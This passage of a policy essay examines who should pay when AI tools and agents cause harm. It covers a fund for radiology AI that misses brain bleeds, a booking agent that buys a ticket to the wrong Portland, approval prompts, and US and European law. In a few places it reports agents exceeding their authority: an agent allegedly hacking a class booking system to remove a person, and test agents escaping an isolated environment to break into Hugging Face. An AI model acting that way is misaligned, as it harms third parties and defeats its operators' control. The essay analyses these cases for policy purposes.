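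An AI injury table could simplify the common cases. It might presume causation if the tool cleared a scan on which a panel later sees bleeding, the patient received t-PA within a day, and the next scan shows a larger bleed. The fund could rebut the presumption with evidence that the stroke had already caused the damage.

Even with such a table, the fund would have to decide which missed bleeds to attribute to the AI. In an earlier example, radiologists working alone missed 16 bleeds a year, and those using the tool missed ten. Suppose they would have missed eight of those ten without the tool, so that it caused only two. If the fund paid for every miss in a workflow that included AI, it would owe $5 million a year, or $167 for each of 30,000 scans. If it paid only for the two misses the tool caused, it would owe $1 million, or $33 a scan. The broad rule could make a useful tool too expensive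 and would be unfair to patients at hospitals without AI. The narrow rule would cost less, but someone would have to identify which two of the ten patients were harmed by the tool.

A hospital could show that an AI contributed to an injury if its radiologists recorded a reading before they saw the AI's result. If a radiologist found a bleed, then changed her mind when the AI cleared the scan, her first reading would be clear evidence of an AI injury. Without that record, the fund would have to guess whether the AI had played a part. The fund could therefore make an independent first reading a condition of cover, which would encourage hospitals to adopt this workflow without anyone having to prove negligence.

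Engstrom describes another standard, proposed by supporters of special health courts, under which a fund would pay for any avoidable injury, whether or not anyone was careless. Experts could judge whether an injury was avoidable from the scan, without working out what happened inside the model. This standard would also cover human misses, so the fund wouldn't have to separate AI-related injuries from others, but it would cost far more. No version of the fund deals well with the spread-out social harms that Tran also mentions, because a fund can only compensate identifiable people.

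### The data a fund could collect

A fund could collect claims for similar injuries that would otherwise be split among separate lawsuits and private settlements. If patients at 20 hospitals were injured after AI tools from several companies missed bleeds on images from the same scanner model, the fund could spot a pattern that each hospital might miss.

The existing vaccine schemes are poor models for this because their figures would not let an official calculate an experience-rated premium or show a designer which product to fix. About 60% of the vaccine programme's awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so a payment is weak evidence of a defect. The programme's published figures group claims by type of vaccine, not by maker, and the COVID-19 scheme does not keep its combined data by manufacturer.

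An AI fund would need each claim to include the model's version, the alert threshold, the suspicion score, the make of scanner, and the radiologist's conclusions before and after seeing the output. It would also need the number of scans each tool had read, since ten injuries in 10,000 scans is a rate 100 times higher than ten in a million. It should collect reports of misses that caused no lasting harm, because they are more common and would reveal a fault sooner.

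Companies whose premiums depended on their record would have a reason to withhold some of this information. The fund could take the logs directly from hospitals and presume that the AI caused the injury if a log was missing. Developers would then have to build tools that stored their scores in a form hospitals could export, since a tool that didn't would cost the fund money and raise its developer's premiums.

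## AI agents that act for a user or a business

An AI agent can take dozens of actions after a single instruction, whereas a head-scan tool produces one result for a radiologist to check. Some of the agent's actions, such as paying for something or deleting files, are hard to undo, but there would be little point in using an agent if a person had to check every action. Usually one company trains the model, another builds it into a product, and others run the websites and payment systems the product uses.

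### One wrong ticket

Suppose a travel company (the deployer) offers a booking agent that runs on another company's model (that company is the developer). A user with a conference in Portland, Maine, asks for the cheapest flight to Portland. The conference address is in his calendar, but the agent doesn't check it and buys a $400 non-refundable ticket to Portland, Oregon.

If an agent takes 40 steps to book a flight and the user spends 15 seconds approving each one, he spends ten minutes, long enough to book the flight himself. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $5. If the agent makes a $400 mistake in one booking out of 100, mistakes cost an average of $4 per booking, so checking every step would cost more than it could save. A single prompt just before payment would take about 13 cents' worth of his time and save an average of $2 per booking if he caught half the mistakes.

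The user might also notice the mistake after the purchase. If a passenger books directly with an airline at least a week before departure, US rules require the airline either to hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow free cancellation for 24 hours. Where free cancellation applies, a clear summary sent right after payment might help the user catch half of the remaining mistakes and reduce the average loss to $1. Always buying a refundable ticket would be a poor alternative if it cost $60 more.

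The travel company's choice depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose it earns $10 a booking, and the prompt makes 3% of users abandon their booking, which costs the company an average of 30 cents a booking. If the company has to refund mistakes, the prompt saves it $2 a booking. If users bear the loss, the prompt saves it nothing directly, although a company that often sent people to the wrong coast would lose customers.

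The developer is in a harder position. If it earns 50 cents a booking from its model, liability for the mistakes that remain after both the prompt and the summary would cost it $1 a booking, so it would have to raise its price or stop the model from making purchases.

The table extends this reasoning to other design choices. Every entry is an inference from the parties' financial incentives, since nobody has compared these rules in practice.

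| Who bears the loss | Approval prompts | Spending limits | Reversibility | Logs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Few, unless customers ask for them | The user sets his own | The cheapest fare, refundable or not | Enough to show what the user authorised | Rare |
| Deployer | One clear prompt before payment | A default cap on each purchase | Direct bookings, with a summary while cancellation is free | The instruction, the screen shown and the approval | The agent stops and asks if the city or date is unclear |
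| Developer | Its contracts require deployers to show them | A cap in every product that uses the model | The model prefers fares the user can cancel | Its own record of the model's steps | The model won't buy non-refundable tickets, or won't buy anything |
| A fund with a flat levy | Few | Whatever the fund will cover | Nobody gains from improving it | Whatever the fund requires for a claim | Rare |

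A fund or deployer that refunded every wrong ticket would also attract dishonest claims. A user who no longer wanted to go to Oregon could claim he had meant Maine. A record of his original instruction would therefore protect whoever had to pay.

### Confirmations, signed payments and terms of service

Some companies already design agents to ask the user for confirmation. In its 2025 system card for Operator, an agent that used a web browser, OpenAI reported that an early version without confirmations made 13 mistakes in 100 test tasks, five of them serious or hard to reverse. After training, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. A company liable for losses in the other 8% would have reason to enforce confirmation outside the model, for example by withholding the card details until the user confirmed.

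Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, makes this kind of control possible with digitally signed records called mandates. A purchase works roughly like this:

1. An intent mandate records what the user wants, including any limits on price or timing.
2. A cart mandate records the exact items and the price. If the user is present, he signs it.
3. If he is away, the agent can buy under an intent mandate he signed earlier, as long as the purchase meets its conditions.
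4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

If the user had signed a mandate for "PWM", the code for the airport in Maine, the payment system could have rejected the Oregon ticket. If he had signed one for "Portland, up to $450", the ticket would have met its conditions, and the signature would have made it easier to hold him responsible. A signature can prove that he approved the mandate, but not that he read it or noticed what it left out.

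Terms of service also tend to leave the loss with the user. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI told users to check output before relying on it and capped its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater. If a court enforced the cap, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of the $400 ticket. Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, says that the leading developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects developers and other suppliers to also require human oversight in their contracts, which would let them blame a deployer that removed the prompt.

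Payment law may not help the user much. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but someone who gives an agent his card has probably authorised it to buy something. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that existing payment rules fit agents poorly, for example when a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than he expected. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, asks whether Visa, which is working with OpenAI on purchasing agents, will take responsibility when an agent buys something the user doesn't want. If it won't, he doubts that anyone will trust the system.

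### Does approving by habit count as consent?

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that many approve without reading. Suppose an agent shows 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are for actions the user wouldn't want. A careful user would reject those 100 and approve 99%. A careless user who rejected 7% at random would approve 93% and stop only about seven of the unwanted actions. To tell careful users from careless ones, a company would have to plant known errors among the prompts, as a developer could do with doctors who approve prescriptions.

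Browser warnings provide better evidence that a prompt's design matters. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million of them in 2013. Users clicked through 70% of the warnings about insecure connections in Chrome, but 33% in Firefox. The browsers had different users as well as different warning screens, so design may not explain the whole gap.

Experienced users also seem to prefer to watch an agent rather than approve each step. In another 2026 study, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they were still paying attention.

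Under agency law, which governs when one person can act for another, a person can authorise something by implication. Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a user might do this by repeatedly letting an AI agent perform a type of task without stepping in. For example, a user who had approved 50 flight bookings might be bound by the 51st even if they hadn't approved it.

One can reasonably argue that the user should pay in that situation. Only he knew for certain which Portland he meant, so he may be the cheapest cost avoider for that mistake. But the travel company, as the deployer, decides how many prompts he sees. If any click made him bear the loss, the company could add 20 routine prompts before the one that mattered. He might then catch 10% of mistakes instead of 50%. The average loss would rise from $2 to $3.60 a booking, and the company would pay none of it.

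Under a narrower rule, the user would bear the loss only if the prompt clearly showed the detail that turned out to be wrong while he could still change it. He would pay if he had approved "Portland, Oregon, non-refundable", but not if he had approved "Complete booking?" This would give deployers a reason to use the single clear prompt in their row of the table. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl suggest something similar: they want agents to describe their plans before acting, so that users can catch problems in time.

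Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, develops the idea into a general framework for agent liability. A court would identify the particular step that caused the harm and use the agent's log to answer four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the permissions the person had granted?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible payment, without asking for confirmation?

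The Oregon ticket passes the first two tests, since the user wanted a flight and the agent was trying to buy one. Yao compares this arrangement to hiring an independent contractor. The client chooses the result but generally isn't liable for the methods the contractor chooses to achieve it. If the agent chose a risky method that the user never approved, Yao would make the developer or deployer that gave it the power to do so bear the loss. If the agent had instead pursued a goal of its own, the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

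Yao applies this framework to a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Under Yao's framework, a general request for meetings would not authorise a commitment that large. The developer or deployer might be liable for letting the agent make the commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation, though Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts.

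Unlike a human contractor, an AI agent can't pay for its own mistakes, so the comparison between them is incomplete. Moving the loss to the developer is therefore a policy choice that agency law doesn't require. Yao also doesn't specify the amount at which a purchase becomes financially significant. A $400 ticket might need confirmation for a student but be routine for a company that buys hundreds.

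Yao points out that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ask for approval before certain technical operations, such as running commands or using the network. These prompts may not come at legally important moments, such as agreeing to a contract or publishing an accusation. A developer that expected to pay under Yao's framework would add prompts at those moments. It would also keep the logs, because if a log were missing, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled it.

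Anthropic has built a mode for Claude Code in which a second AI model blocks risky actions, so that users see fewer approval prompts. This check missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. A developer that replaces the user's approval with its own software would probably find it harder to argue that the user had consented to the action.

### Blaming the software or the user

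California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

The law doesn't make anyone strictly liable. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a claimant suing in negligence still has to prove every element of the claim. Negligence law also rarely compensates purely financial losses, so the ticket buyer would probably have to rely on his contract or on consumer law. The law's main effect on design may be indirect. A company that can't blame its software has more reason to blame the user, so a record of the user's approval becomes more valuable.

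In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the passenger could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments, which shows how a court might deal with them. The passenger could recover a purely financial loss because his claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a type of negligence that covers careless statements people rely on.

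In 2026, a German regional court rejected a similar argument about checking (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above search results, had wrongly linked a Munich publishing house and one of its companies to subscription scams. The publishers complained by email on 2 February, and Google told them to use an online form. A search eight days later still produced a similar summary. On 28 May, the court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

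Google had argued that it only displayed information from other websites, so it should be liable only after someone had told it about an obvious violation. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that users need search results to navigate the internet, but the court didn't think they needed the summaries in the same way. The court also held that Google could not rely on users to check a summary that read like a complete answer and carried no visible warning, even if it linked to its sources. Schneier adds that the court rejected the argument that people generally know not to trust AI blindly, so a standard disclaimer might not have helped much.

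*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (Tech Times, 2026) reported in June that Google would appeal the ruling. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may also consider the question in another case. Vetrugno notes that a higher regional court in Hamm found a similar duty under unfair-competition law on 12 May and allowed an appeal.

The Munich ruling has limited relevance to approval prompts. The publishers were not using Google's AI and had no chance to correct it, so it would have been odd to make them bear the loss because someone else could have checked its output. The Portland traveller, however, could have checked. The Munich court also ordered Google to stop making the statements and did not award damages. Its ruling would be more useful to someone harmed by an agent they had never dealt with.

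### Replacing an employee with software

If a clerk at the travel company had carelessly booked the wrong Portland, the company would be vicariously liable. Diamantis (2022) warns in *Employed Algorithms* that this rule, which developed for human employees, applies awkwardly, if at all, to software, and that some companies are automating work to limit their liability.

Suppose the company's clerks make 1,000 mistakes a year that cost customers $400 each, and 60% of the customers can prove that a clerk was careless, so the company pays $240,000. It then replaces the clerks with an agent that makes 1,500 such mistakes, but only 10% of customers can prove that the company was at fault in choosing or supervising it. Customers' losses rise from $400,000 to $600,000, while the company's payments fall to $60,000.

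Diamantis would treat software as an employee for liability purposes where a company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. If 60% of the customers could then prove their case, the company would pay $360,000, and the agent would no longer reduce its liability. The company might still prefer the agent to save on salaries, which is probably a more common reason to automate than fear of lawsuits.

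A court applying this rule would have to decide what counts as carelessness in software. It could compare the agent with a careful clerk or with other agents. A jury would understand the comparison with a clerk more easily, but an agent may make mistakes that no clerk would and avoid many that clerks make.

AB 316 bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI agent acted autonomously, but it doesn't make the company liable for the agent's acts as it would be for a clerk's. The Air Canada decision suggests that courts may impose similar liability without a new rule, at least when a company's software gives customers false information.

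### When one agent uses another

Agents can also pass work to other agents. In one version of the ticket example, the user's assistant, from company X, finds "Portland, Maine" in his calendar but tells company Y's flight-search agent only "Portland". Y's agent picks the Oregon flight because it is cheaper, and company Z's agent pays. A court could see from a record of each message that X's assistant had left out the state, but without that record each company could blame the other two.

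Srinivasan argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that current law assumes one identifiable system acting for one person. When an agent chooses other agents as it works, there may be no human who selected the combination. AB 316 stops the companies involved from blaming the AI, but doesn't divide the loss between them. Srinivasan proposes a mandatory log of every handoff that records each agent's instructions, output and developer. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because the log is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent it describes.

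Lawmakers would still have to choose how to divide the loss. Srinivasan mentions three options, and each would probably favour a different design:

| Rule | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Each company can owe the full amount | Companies avoid partners with little money or insurance |
| Each pays according to its fault | Each keeps its own logs, and evidence of the others' mistakes becomes valuable |
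| The company whose agent coordinates the task is presumed responsible | It works only with agents that log their actions, or uses only its own |

The third rule would give the user an obvious company to sue, but it could give large companies a reason to shut out small ones. Logs also pose a privacy risk to users, since a record detailed enough to settle a dispute may contain their calendar, location and card details.

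### How far the model's developer should answer

An agent can also affect people who, unlike a ticket buyer with an agent, never chose to use one. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case in which a user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed someone else to make room. The person removed had no contract with anyone involved and never saw an approval prompt.

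An AI agent can cause harm when there is no user to share the blame. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a follow-up investigation found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack. Because the agents were still being tested, a spending cap or an approval prompt in a finished product would have made no difference.

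Some people want developers to be strictly liable for such harms. At a Senate hearing in September, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University urged Congress to adopt that rule. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would apply it only when the most powerful systems cause catastrophic harm. But Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that the company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or protected its model. Calo thinks liability for negligence can still lead to better safeguards, as it has in computer security.

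Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models. One reason is that many of a model's benefits go to people who don't pay the developer. A strictly liable developer would pay for the harm but collect only some of the benefit, so it might withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Under negligence, a court can weigh those wider benefits when deciding whether a release was reasonable.

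Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law so that courts compensate some financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. A claimant could also go to a jury without further proof of carelessness if the model had done something like a crime, or had clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safety. The person removed from the fitness class could probably use this second rule, because hacking is a crime. The Portland traveller would find that harder, because misunderstanding an ambiguous instruction is an ordinary mistake.

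Under such a rule, a developer would have more reason to train its model to refuse certain actions even when a user asks for them, but it might have less reason to look for dangers nobody else had noticed. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although the public depends on them to do so. He therefore thinks liability has to be combined with regulation that requires developers to investigate. The earlier finding that public reports of medical device problems were associated with more lawsuits gives his concern some support.

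Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, suggests that strict liability could also have the drawbacks of reducing open-source development and pushing AI companies into their customers' businesses. Both effects are plausible in the ticket example. A developer that publishes its model can't make a travel company show a prompt. If a developer had to pay for every wrong ticket, it might prefer to run the booking service itself.

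### The White House and Congress

The Trump administration has favoured lawsuits over new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October a White House task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify the consequences if they failed to.

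This approach depends on laws that may not cover agents well. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who pays for damage by an agent or how careful its developer must be. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to provide if neither the user nor the developer wanted the agent to break in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that it's possible no one would be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

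Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gaps:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's AI agent bill | Make developers and users liable for hacking by agents | Announced in late September 2026 |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers, even careful ones | Draft released in October 2026 |
| Warner's AI AGENT Act | Set duties for agents that act for consumers | Introduced on 21 July 2026 and sent to a Senate committee |
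| Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act | Let people sue over AI under federal product liability law | Introduced in September 2025 |

Accounts of the Hawley–Murphy bill differ. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a plan to make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes liability for developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Such a failure would be easier to prove than recklessness. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, while Roll Call reported the same day that they were planning to.

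The AI LEAD Act would also affect how deployers use a developer's model. A deployer could be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, it could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A travel company would then have reason to buy from a large developer and leave the product unmodified. It might even avoid adding its own safeguards if a court could treat them as a substantial modification.

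The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the June draft of Warner's bill. The draft would require an agent to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and within the user's reasonable expectations. The agent would also have to keep real-time records and give them to the user. It could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's express and specific consent, so one company's assistant would have to ask the user before using other companies' agents. No contract could waive these duties.

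However, Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill leaves open how users, sellers, platforms and agent providers would share the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The draft told the Federal Trade Commission to develop proposals on harm from an agent's "genuine mistake", but only harm to businesses and the government. An airline might therefore get protection from an agent's mistaken booking before the passenger did.

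None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed will lapse in January. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still saw important gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Until the law changes, the Portland traveller's best chance of getting his $400 back is probably to notice the mistake while he can still cancel.
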